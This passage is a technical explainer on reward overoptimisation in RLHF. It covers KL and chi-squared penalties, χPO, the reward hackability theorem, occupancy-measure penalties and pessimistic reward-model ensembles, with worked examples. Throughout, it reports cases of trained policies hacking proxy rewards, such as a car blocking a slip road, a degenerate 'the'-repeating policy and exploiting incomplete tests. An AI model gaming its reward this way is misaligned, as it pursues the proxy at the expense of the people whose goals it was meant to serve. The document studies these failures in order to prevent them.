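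The new score achieved 34% success, compared with 70% for a simpler score, when used with another version of the simulator whose predictions drifted further from realistic states. It had to judge predicted states unlike those in its training data, and the same kind of shift makes reward models unreliable.

Average accuracy can also be a poor guide to which simulator is safe to plan with. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), the simulator with the most accurate one-step predictions was the worst of three for planning over long distances. The simulators also differed in how much past information they used, which may explain the result. Still, the result fits the decomposition, in which the limit on regret depends on the largest error among the policies considered.

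*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) presents the clearest challenge to short horizons. Its agents learned from fixed datasets by simulating futures of 64 to 512 steps, and versions limited to short simulations failed. To evaluate an action, the method adds up the simulated rewards for H steps, then adds a learned estimate of all later rewards, multiplied by γ^H. With γ = 0.99, the learned estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but less than 1% after 512. These estimates tended to be much too high, so long simulations removed more error than they added.

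This is consistent with the earlier results for two reasons. First, Jiang and colleagues lowered the discount factor, which gives distant rewards less weight, while Ni and colleagues left it unchanged and varied how far ahead the agent simulates. Second, Ni and colleagues trained several simulators and ended a simulated future when their predictions differed too much, so the method was still limited where data was sparse. Across 33 datasets, it performed about as well as leading methods that penalise unfamiliar actions, and it set new records on 7.

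### Can a restriction rule out reward hacking?

Restricting the policy class can reduce the harm from errors in the learned reward, but eliminating that harm is much harder. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable on a class of policies if switching from one policy in the class to another can raise one reward while lowering the other. If no such switch exists, improving the learned reward within the class can never reduce the true reward.

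Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If its reward counts the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's preference between any two of the eight possible sets of rooms, though it sometimes gives two sets the same value when the owner doesn't.

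This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans all three rooms on 40% of days and nothing on the others. Its own reward averages 0.8 and the owner's averages 1.2. If it switches to cleaning only the attic every day, its own reward rises to 1 and the owner's falls to 1.

The same argument works generally. Cleaning only the attic is halfway between the worst and best outcomes by the robot's reward, but only a third of the way by the owner's. The two rewards therefore rank attic cleaning and any mixture of the best and worst policies that falls between those two fractions in opposite orders. To avoid all such conflicts, every policy must sit at the same fraction on both scales, which means the two rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they give the same ranking or one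 of them is trivial, meaning that it values every policy equally.

Restricting the class to policies that score well on the learned reward does not help, because the theorem applies to any class that includes every small adjustment to some policy's action probabilities. But for a finite class of policies that are not all alike, unhackable reward pairs always exist, even after excluding trivial rewards and pairs that rank the policies identically.

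The positive result has limited practical value because it guarantees only that a suitable reward exists for a finite set of policies, and the learned reward may not be suitable. A developer choosing among ten finished models could have people compare all 45 pairs and check the ranking directly. Training a language model searches a continuous range of policies, so the developer can't compare every pair. The impossibility theorem does not settle that case either, because a network with a fixed number of parameters can't adjust every probability independently.

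Hackability is also a strict standard, since one tiny reversal between two policies that training would never reach is enough to make a pair of rewards hackable. The decomposition is more useful for training because it measures how much the errors could reduce true reward.

### Limiting the parameters of a language model

Developers already restrict training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), mainly to save memory. LoRA freezes a model's original weights and adds a trainable correction to selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two much thinner matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

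If limiting the number of trained parameters prevented overoptimisation, a model trained with LoRA should need a KL penalty less. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) tested this in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*. They used PPO to train about 0.2% of the parameters of LLaMA 7B, an open language model. A group of language models then compared its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. LLaMA's win rate was 37.0% before PPO, 48.2% after PPO without a KL penalty, and 47.5% and 46.7% after PPO with two versions of the penalty. They also found that PPO made responses less factual, but that LoRA largely avoided this.

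Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA itself may limit the policy enough to make the penalty unnecessary, but their evidence is inconclusive. They lacked the computing power to train the full model without a penalty, so removing it might have been equally harmless without LoRA. The penalty was also small (β = 0.02) and may have had little effect. Win rates levelled off after about 100 training steps, and a much longer run might have led to a decline.

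Counting parameters does not provide a useful guarantee for ordinary training either. Sun and colleagues trained 16.7 million parameters, which gives a far smaller class of policies than training the full model. But if each parameter could take 65,536 values, Hoeffding's inequality would still require about 3 billion trials of every policy to reduce the error term to 0.35.

Another finding makes low-rank adapters look less promising as a safeguard. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), LoRA can match full training in reinforcement learning even at the lowest ranks, perhaps because reinforcement learning requires relatively little change to a model. If a tiny adapter can hold everything useful that the model learns from its reward, it can probably hold an exploit too. Many exploits are simple. Writing longer answers or flattering the user may take no more capacity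 than becoming more helpful, and one policy that Kwa and colleagues trained learned little more than to repeat the word "the".

Gao and colleagues found that policy size had only a weak effect, which also counts against the idea, though they compared whole models of different sizes rather than varying the number of trainable parameters. A direct test would train adapters of several ranks, along with the full model, against the same reward model until true reward fell. The restriction itself would be helping if the small adapters' true reward peaked higher or fell less. If they only took longer to reach the same decline, they would seem safer because they trained more slowly.

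A restriction is more likely to remove the right policies if it targets a known flaw in the reward model. For example, the reward model for Reddit summaries overrated length, and a limit of 48 tokens restricts how far a policy can exploit that error. The limit applies to every prompt, including unfamiliar ones, whereas a small adapter can behave in unexpected ways on prompts unlike those in training. But a fixed limit can become too strict when the prompts change. A limit of 48 tokens may leave plenty of room to summarise a Reddit post, but it would rule out any adequate summary of a long contract.

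## Penalising distance from a reference policy

A developer can use a distance penalty without knowing which flaws to guard against, whereas a token limit works only against a known flaw. How well the penalty works depends on how distance is measured, because some measures increase very little when the policy changes in ways that exploit a reward model's errors.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

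DPO starts from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, which takes only a few steps to derive. For a single prompt, the objective is

Σ π · r̂ − β · Σ π · ln(π / π₀)

Since r̂ is the same as β · ln e^(r̂/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β · Σ π · ln( π / (π₀ · e^(r̂/β)) )

The product π₀ · e^(r̂/β) is not yet a policy, because its values do not sum to one. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a policy that can be called π_β, and the objective becomes

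β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β)

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best choice is π_β. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same short proof and notes that it is mathematically the standard justification for variational inference, a way of approximating Bayesian updates.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) builds on this connection by treating the reference policy as the prior, e^(r̂/β) as the evidence, and π_β as the posterior. Lowering β gives the evidence more weight, so a change from 1 to 0.1 has the same effect as receiving the same evidence from ten independent sources. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes a strong penalty as a modest update on an observation, and a weak penalty as treating the observation as close to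 certain.

On this view the penalty is useful even if the reward is perfect. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Researchers have seen the resulting loss of fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to keep a full distribution even when someone wants only one good summary: it lets a developer measure the model's uncertainty, and the single most probable output is often poor.

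The Bayesian view also separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it. A developer can train a policy towards π_β, or leave the reference policy unchanged and filter or reweight its samples. If the target gives too much probability to an overrated response, a training algorithm that matches the target more closely will produce a worse policy.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model is an exploitable proxy and that their account is little help in choosing β. Their formula also divides every score by the same β, whether the score is based on thousands of similar comparisons or none, whereas a careful Bayesian would give less weight to unreliable evidence.

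### How one rare error can take over

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain bad response with probability 1 in 10,000. The reward model wrongly scores it 1 and correctly scores everything else 0. With β = 0.1, the KL-penalised optimum multiplies the bad response's weight by e¹⁰, about 22,000. Its probability becomes

(0.0001 × 22,026) / (0.0001 × 22,026 + 0.9999) ≈ 69%

The policy has moved 5.7 nats from the reference policy, for a penalty of 0.57, and has gained 0.69 in learned reward, so the change improves the objective.

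The chi-squared divergence penalises this change far more heavily. Let z be a response's probability ratio, π/π₀. At the optimum under a KL penalty, the reward gap between two responses equals β times the gap in ln z. Now take a chi-squared penalty equal to half the average of (z − 1)² under the reference policy. The reward gap then equals β times the gap in z, provided both responses keep some probability. A reward gap of 1 at β = 0.1 therefore allows a gap of only 10 between the ratios. The other responses keep ratios close to 1, so the bad response has a ratio of about 11 and a probability of about 0.1%.

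| β | Probability of the bad response, KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 0.11% |
| 0.05 | More than 99.9% | 0.21% |
| 0.01 | More than 99.9% | 1.0% |

Under the KL penalty, halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 takes the bad response from a small share of the policy's outputs to most of them, whereas under the chi-squared penalty, halving β roughly doubles that response's probability.

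A developer could get the same protection by strengthening the KL penalty, but would lose more improvement on other prompts. A KL penalty with β of about 0.42 also holds the bad response to 0.11%. But on another prompt, where a response that is truly better by 1 has a reference probability of 10%, the policy gives that response a probability of only 55% under this KL penalty, compared with 100% under the chi-squared penalty with β = 0.1. The chi-squared penalty lets the policy shift probability freely among responses the reference policy often gives, but restricts shifts towards those it rarely gives, where the data are least informative.

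However, this protection applies regardless of a response's true quality. If the 1-in-10,000 response really were better than everything else, the chi-squared penalty would still leave its probability at 0.1%.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues, who defined the coverage coefficient in the form used earlier, built this penalty into a training method called chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO). It differs from DPO in essentially one line. DPO takes the reward implied by a policy to be β · ln z, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. χPO uses

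β · (z + ln z)

and fits the comparisons in the same way. Suppose β = 0.1 and a policy has made response A eight times as likely as before while leaving B unchanged. DPO reads this as a reward gap of 0.21 and predicts that labelers will pick A 55% of the time. χPO reads the same change as a gap of 0.91 and predicts 71%. A policy trained with χPO therefore needs to move much less to account for the same preferences.

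The logarithm remains because it lets one work backwards from the policy to the reward. In the 10% example, the pure chi-squared penalty makes this impossible by reducing the probability of every other response to exactly zero. A KL term keeps every probability positive. Its weight can be as small as the developer likes, because the theoretical guarantee is the same for any positive weight up to 1. χPO also clips very large reward gaps.

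The guarantee compares the trained policy π̂ with any other policy π* the developer might have wanted. Let ε be the root mean squared error in the learned reward gaps between pairs of responses from the reference policy. Leaving out constant factors, the shortfall J(π*) − J(π̂) is at most

ε · √C(π*) + β · C(π*) + ε²/β

The coverage coefficient of the trained policy is missing from this formula, although a policy that exploits errors may have a huge one. By the coverage inequality, the learned reward can overrate the trained policy by roughly ε · √C(π̂). The penalty subtracts an amount proportional to β · C(π̂), which grows faster. However large C(π̂) becomes, the difference

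ε · √C(π̂) − β · C(π̂)

never exceeds ε²/(4β). A KL penalty offers no such cancellation, because a policy can have a large coverage coefficient at almost no KL divergence.

Theorists call this a single-policy guarantee because the amount of data needed depends only on how well the data cover π*. The corresponding results for DPO and plain maximisation are all-policy guarantees, which require the data to cover every policy the optimiser might choose. Suppose π* always gives a response that the reference policy gives half the time, so π* has a coefficient of 2. If the rarest possible response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the reference policy, the largest coefficient is 10,000, and the all-policy guarantee requires about 5,000 times as many comparisons. When the data barely cover the best policy, the single-policy guarantee is weak for that policy and ensures only that the learned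 policy does about as well as policies the data do cover.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons come from the reference policy, rewards are bounded, and the set of policies includes the best one under the penalty. One of the bound's hidden constants grows as e^(2R), where R is the range of true rewards. This factor is about 7 for a range of 1 and about 22,000 for a range of 5. The bound is therefore more useful for understanding what the data must cover than for estimating how many comparisons a developer should buy.

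Dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption weakens the guarantee. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a single-policy guarantee if preferences can be circular, so that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In their counterexample, some shortfall remains however many comparisons the developer collects. For this case they offer an iterative version of χPO, whose guarantee needs broader coverage, but not coverage of every policy.

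β is hard to choose in practice. With ε = 0.1 and C(π*) = 4, the three parts of the bound are each 0.2 when β = 0.05, and total 0.6. Making β ten times smaller or larger raises the total to about 2.2. The best β depends on the coverage and true reward of policies the developer hasn't evaluated, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from the data. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n, for n comparisons, avoids the need for that knowledge, but the bound then grows with C(π*) instead of its square root. For a comparison policy with a coefficient of 100, this makes the guarantee ten times weaker.

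An example in the same paper shows the guarantee's practical effect. The reference policy gives a safe response, with reward 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, each have a probability of 1 in 2,000. All other responses have reward 0. With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the learned reward may then have their values swapped. If it does, with β = 0.05, DPO puts 96% of its probability on the rare response with reward 0, while χPO puts 0.5% on it and more than 99% on the safe response. Even with the best β, DPO puts only about 94% on the safe response.

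But the learned reward could also have been right, in which case DPO would have earned nearly 1. If both outcomes are equally likely, each method earns about 0.5 on average. Here χPO protects against the bad case but doesn't raise the average, so it is most useful to a developer who can't tolerate that case or has reason to think the rare, high-scoring responses are usually bad.

### The summarisation experiment

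Huang and colleagues tested χPO on the Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the trained models' summaries beat a baseline, and averaged the win rates over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
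| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting for DPO, one pass with β = 0.05, the difference between DPO and χPO is within the margin of error. When training goes on too long or the penalty is too weak, DPO fails almost completely, while χPO's win rate stays near 50%. χPO can still overoptimise, as its win rate at β = 0.05 fell by 8 points between the second and fourth passes.

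A given β sets a different strength of penalty for each method, because χPO adds a chi-squared term to the KL term. The measured KL divergence confirms that χPO stayed closer to the reference policy, which may explain part of its advantage in each row. The methods' best results, 56.5% against 55.8%, give no sign that χPO reaches a higher peak. The experiment does support the conclusion that χPO is much less sensitive to a badly chosen β. The paper claims robustness over two orders of magnitude, but the two values in its table differ by a factor of ten.

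### Guaranteeing an improvement from a correlated reward

The χPO guarantee concerns errors from limited data. More data will not correct a reward that is misspecified, such as one that leaves out part of what people want. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a chi-squared penalty that also covers misspecified rewards.

They first define reward hacking relative to a base policy, which plays the same role as the reference policy. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. The definition excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and policies that are merely mediocre. A policy can be past its peak, and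 so overoptimised, without having hacked its reward in this sense.

One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few automated cars share a road with human drivers. The true goal is short journeys and the proxy is high average speed, which go together in ordinary driving. But an automated car trained on average speed learns to stop on the slip road and block it, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars behind it wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation measured on their driving did not reveal the problem.

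How much true reward can a policy lose this way? Rescale the true reward and the proxy so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Call the rescaled rewards t and p, and let r now stand for their correlation. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for is p − r·t. Under the base policy its mean is 0 and its variance is

1 + r² − 2r · r = 1 − r²

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, switching to a new policy π can raise the average of this part by at most √((1 − r²)(C(π) − 1)). Rearranging gives

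gain in t ≥ (1/r) · [ gain in p − √(1 − r²) · √(C(π) − 1) ]

Both gains are measured in standard deviations. If the bracket is positive, true reward must have improved. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose maximising the bracket, which means penalising the square root of the chi-squared divergence with a strength of √(1 − r²).

That strength is the standard deviation of the part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward. It is 0.8 when the correlation r is 0.6, 0.31 when r is 0.95, and 0.14 when r is 0.99, so even a very good proxy needs a noticeable penalty.

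Suppose r = 0.8 and a policy with C = 2 raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations. True reward must then rise by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.375. If the same gain in the proxy requires C = 5, the bound is (0.9 − 1.2)/0.8, or −0.375, and the policy might be worse than the base policy. The factor 1/r may seem to favour weak proxies, but for a given gain in the proxy and a given C, the guaranteed improvement always rises with r. (The paper's main text states this the wrong way round.)

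A developer can estimate r for a learned reward from its mean squared error. If that error is at most 5% of the true reward's variance under the base policy, r is at least 0.95. Measuring the error still requires some trustworthy judgements of true reward.

The bound also doesn't guarantee that optimisation will help. For every r strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem where some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. Maximising the bound then gives no reason to leave the base policy, and staying there is safe but brings no improvement. They also construct problems, again for every r, where maximising the bound gives the policy with the highest true reward. Which case applies to a real system is an empirical question.

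### Comparing states as well as actions

For an agent that acts over many steps, C in this bound compares two policies' occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure describes how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there, usually with less weight on later steps. The standard penalty in RLHF compares only the policies' action probabilities in the situations the new policy encounters.

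The difference matters because small changes in action accumulate. Suppose a patient's blood sugar is in the healthy range, and the base policy has a 1% chance per step of choosing a dose that lets it leave that range permanently. A new policy that raises this chance to 2% differs from the base policy by only 0.004 nats per step, but after 50 steps the chance that the patient is still in the healthy range is 36% instead of 61%. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward prioritised reducing the cost of insulin. One policy usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy, but it led to blood sugar levels far outside the healthy range.

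They also prove that, for a very broad family of penalties on action probabilities, including KL and chi-squared penalties of any strength, there is some environment where a policy improves the penalised objective but earns less true reward than the base policy.

For an ordinary chatbot, the two penalties agree if the whole response counts as one action, because the only situations are then the prompts, which the policy does not influence. With KL divergence, they also agree when each token counts as an action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The penalties differ when a model uses tools or talks with a user over several turns, because its actions then affect what it sees next.

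Occupancy measures are hard to calculate, so the team trained a second network to tell which policy a situation and action came from. Its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength found for each method. Higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Actions, KL | Actions, chi-squared | States and actions, KL | States and actions, chi-squared |
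|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as actions | Same as actions |

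Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the base policy. Penalising differences in actions alone barely helped in the glucose and pandemic problems, while including states gave a large improvement for glucose and a modest one for the pandemic. Whether the penalty used KL or chi-squared mattered less than what it compared, except in the tomato problem, a small grid where a robot can stand in a sprinkler and see every plant as watered. Comparing states alone with KL gave the best result in the pandemic simulation, −10.24, but comparing them with chi-squared barely improved on the base policy in traffic.

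For the chatbot, the proxy was a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter one stood in for the true reward. GPT-4o mini also compared the trained policies with the base policy. The median win rate was 52.8% with the chi-squared penalty and 51.5% with KL. The penalties differed more in their spread across runs. Win rates ranged from 52.0% to 54.0% with chi-squared and from 11.9% to 53.8% with KL, because one of the five KL runs hacked the reward. Five runs are too few to estimate how often that would happen.

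These results are best cases, because the team picked each penalty strength by the true reward it produced. In the traffic runs, the best strength for the chi-squared penalty on states and actions gave a median true reward of −1.15 thousand. At a quarter of that strength, the median fell to −54 thousand, almost as bad as with no penalty. At five times the best strength, it was −1.85 thousand, still better than the base policy. A developer who can't measure true reward well should therefore err towards a penalty that is too strong.

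The experiments also depart from the theory. To keep training stable, the team clipped the penalty and discarded the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating the divergence. The chi-squared divergence is meant to capture extreme ratios, so the lower bound does not strictly apply to the trained policies. In the pandemic simulation, the best penalty on states and actions was far weaker than the formula gives for any plausible correlation, which suggests that the worst case the formula is designed for did not arise there.

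### What a strong penalty costs

A penalty holds the policy close to everything the reference policy does, including its mistakes. Suppose a summariser invents a detail in 90% of its summaries, and the reward model correctly scores accurate summaries 1 point higher. With β = 1, the KL-penalised optimum is accurate only 23% of the time. This rises to 45% with β = 0.5 and to more than 99.9% with β = 0.1, but at β = 0.1 the rare error in the earlier example had a probability of 69%. No single β is right for both prompts, because the penalty can't distinguish a common fault that the reward model identifies correctly from a rare response that it overrates.

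Laidlaw and colleagues also trained policies directly on the true reward in most of their environments, which gives some idea of how much true reward is lost to the penalty. In traffic and glucose, the best penalised policy achieved about 85% of the improvement over the base policy that true-reward training achieved. In the pandemic simulation, it achieved only about a fifth. Some of the shortfall comes from the proxy itself, which ignores the political downside of restrictions, so a weaker penalty would not necessarily recover it.

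A developer can reduce the drawback of this penalty by improving the reference policy or by updating it during training. Ackermann and colleagues got most of their improvement on summaries by measuring distance from a more recent policy. Updating the reference provides less protection, because many small changes can add up to a policy whose responses are very different from any that people compared.

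A filter works better than a penalty for a fault that is easy to detect. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never swear. The target policy gives zero probability to every response containing a swear word and keeps the relative probabilities of all the others. A KL penalty with finite rewards can't produce this policy, because every response the reference policy can give keeps a nonzero probability.

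### Can developers drop the KL penalty?

Several recipes from 2025 and 2026 for training models on checkable answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, leave out the KL penalty for good reasons. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one is as accurate for unusual responses as for familiar ones, so moving away from the reference policy does not make the reward less reliable. Learning to reason at length may also require large changes from a reference policy that answers briefly. Calculating the penalty also requires running a second model on every response.

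The argument about accuracy does not apply to learned rewards, which become less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference. A learned reward can also score an exploit above every good response, so optimisation can push the policy towards the exploit even on prompts it already handles well. A checker that awards 0 or 1 can't score an exploit above a correct answer, so a policy gains no extra reward by exploiting the checker on a problem it already solves. It may still learn to exploit an incomplete set of tests on problems it can't solve.

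Loss of variety also matters less when one correct answer is enough. It can still hurt accuracy in mathematics, where a common method is to sample many solutions and take the most frequent answer, which helps only if the samples differ.

The evidence that learned rewards need an explicit KL penalty is weaker than the penalty's popularity suggests. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL divergence, as experiments by Gao and colleagues indicated. PPO also limits the size of each update, so the policy still moves gradually without the penalty. Sun and colleagues saw no harm from removing a small penalty in a short run with low-rank adapters.

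In all of these cases something else kept the policy from moving too far. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained their chatbot with PPO and no penalty, its true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16, so PPO's small updates alone did not protect it. A developer using a learned reward can reasonably drop the KL term if another limit replaces it, such as a stopping point chosen with fresh human judgements. The success of unpenalised training on checkable answers is not evidence that training on a learned reward needs no limit.

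## Pessimism: lowering the reward where the data are thin

Pessimism lowers the reward where it is uncertain, whereas a distance penalty lowers it for every departure from the reference policy, however well the comparisons support that departure. The developer estimates how far each score could be from the truth, subtracts a margin based on that estimate, and optimises the policy against the lowered scores.

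Suppose labelers have compared many summaries of a familiar kind, whose estimated reward is 0.7 ± 0.05, but very few of an unusual kind, whose estimated reward is 0.9 ± 0.5. A policy that maximises the estimated reward writes the unusual summaries. A pessimistic policy instead maximises the lower confidence bound, which is the bottom of the range, so it writes the familiar ones because their bound is 0.65 rather than 0.4.

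Pessimism avoids a loss of about 0.3 if the unusual summaries are really worth 0.4, but forgoes a gain of about 0.7 if they are worth 1.4. If both estimates are right on average, the unusual summaries are better by 0.2, so a developer who cares only about expected reward should choose them.

Pessimism becomes more useful when the optimiser can search many barely tested options. Suppose there are 100 unusual kinds of summary, all truly worth 0.4, and the errors in their estimated rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 0.25. The highest estimate averages about 1.03, so plain maximisation almost always picks an unusual kind and gets 0.4. Subtracting 0.5 lowers that estimate to about 0.53, below the 0.65 for familiar summaries, and the pessimistic policy chooses the familiar summaries about 87% of the time. With a million unusual kinds, the highest estimate would average about 1.6 and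 a margin of 0.5 would be too small, so the margin has to grow with the number of options searched.

A developer who knew that unusual summaries tend to be worth about 0.4 could get the same protection by shrinking the estimates towards that figure, as Smith and Winkler recommend. Pessimism is most useful to a developer who doesn't know this, or who minds a bad outcome more than missing a good one.

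### Why the data need to cover only one good policy

Let w(π) be a margin wide enough that the estimate Ĵ(π) is within w(π) of the true reward J(π), for every policy. The pessimistic choice π̂ is the policy with the highest Ĵ − w. For any other policy π*,

J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − w(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*) − w(π*) ≥ J(π*) − 2w(π*)

The first and last inequalities hold because the margins cover the errors, and the middle one holds because π̂ has the highest lower bound. If π* is the best policy, regret is at most 2w(π*), which does not depend on the uncertainty about the chosen policy. Plain maximisation guarantees only that regret is at most w(π*) plus the margin of the policy it chooses, and that policy may be the most uncertain of all. If the familiar summaries are the best, the bounds on regret are 0.1 for pessimism and 0.55 for plain maximisation.

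The same inequality holds when π* is the reference policy. The comparisons usually cover that policy well, so pessimism should seldom leave a developer with a much worse policy than the one they had before training. χPO has this single-policy guarantee, and its chi-squared penalty is an implicit form of pessimism.

Pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try anything new. Huang and colleagues credit works including *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) and *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) with establishing it in simple settings, such as those with few situations and actions.

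Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, applied the argument to human preferences. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and fit the weights in the usual way. They prove that maximising this fitted reward fails in some problems. Their pessimistic method takes all the rewards that fit the comparisons nearly as well and scores each policy by the lowest value it gets under any of them. This method learns at a nearly optimal rate if the comparisons cover a good policy.

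To see where the margins come from, suppose a reward has two features: whether a summary uses full sentences and whether it quotes the post. Labelers have made 10,000 comparisons in which only the sentences differ and 100 in which only the quotation does. When labelers are split fairly evenly, the standard error of a weight is about 2/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. That gives 0.02 for full sentences and 0.2 for quotation, so a policy that relies on quotation loses ten times as much to the margin as one that relies on full sentences. Language models have no such short list of features, so researchers have had to find other ways to measure uncertainty.

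### Disagreement between reward models

One way is to train several reward models and see how much their scores differ. Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five on identical data. The members started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random starting values of the layer that outputs the score and in the order of the training examples. The team compared three ways of combining the scores:

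- the mean;
- the minimum;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the five models score response A at 1.9, 1.8, 2.0, 1.9 and 0.4, and response B at 1.3, 1.2, 1.4, 1.3 and 1.3. A has the higher mean, 1.6 to 1.3, even though one model gives it only 0.4, but B has the higher minimum, 1.2 to 0.4. With the variance penalty, A scores 1.42 and B scores 1.30 when λ is 0.5. When λ is 1, A falls to 1.24 and ranks below B, which stays at 1.30.

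In the best-of-n experiments, which used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three rules beat optimising a single reward model. They improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with a quarter of the labels flipped. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation in either case. The mean did overoptimise with noisy labels, because one model's inflated score can still raise it.

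With PPO, which moves the policy much further, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped the rest without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a weight of 0.2. The ensembles therefore let the policy move further before the reward became unreliable. They still helped when the reward models were almost as large as the policy, so they are not just a substitute for bigger reward models.

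An ensemble can reveal only the errors on which its members differ. Each model's error has a part shared by all the models and an individual part. The spread between the scores measures the individual part, and averaging more models shrinks only that part. If all five models overrate padded summaries by 1 point, that error adds nothing to the spread, and no rule for combining their scores will remove it. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share such a bias, because it is in the data.

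Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found this limit in practice. They used ensembles both to train policies and to choose between finished responses. Ensembles of separately pretrained models generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, the kind Coste and colleagues used, and both kinds beat single models. But even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate several forms of reward hacking, because every member made similar mistakes. The gold-model experiments may understate this problem, since their labels come from another reward model and lack the biases that human labellers share.

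### A full distribution of rewards

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula. The paper replaces the single score with a distributional reward model, which gives a probability distribution p over the possible rewards of each response. An ensemble is a rough version of this, with equal probability on each member's score.

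Now imagine an adversary who may replace p with a gloomier distribution Q but pays β · KL(Q ‖ p) for doing so. The response's effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach, adding the average reward under Q to the payment. The algebra that gives the best policy under a KL penalty also solves this problem, and the result is

effective reward = −β · ln( average of e^(−r/β) under p )

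When β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing p, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the worst score, and the formula gives the minimum. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the effective reward is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

The table applies the formula to the two responses above. The normal approximation for A uses only the mean and variance of its five scores.

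| β | A, exact formula | A, normal approximation | B, exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | −0.22 | 1.28 |
| Close to 0 | 0.40 | No lower limit | 1.20 |

At β = 0.1 the approximation puts A below the lowest score any of the five models gave it, a value the ensemble's scores don't support. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because five scores are too few to estimate the shape of a distribution. Five scores are barely enough to estimate the variance, with a typical relative error of about 71%.

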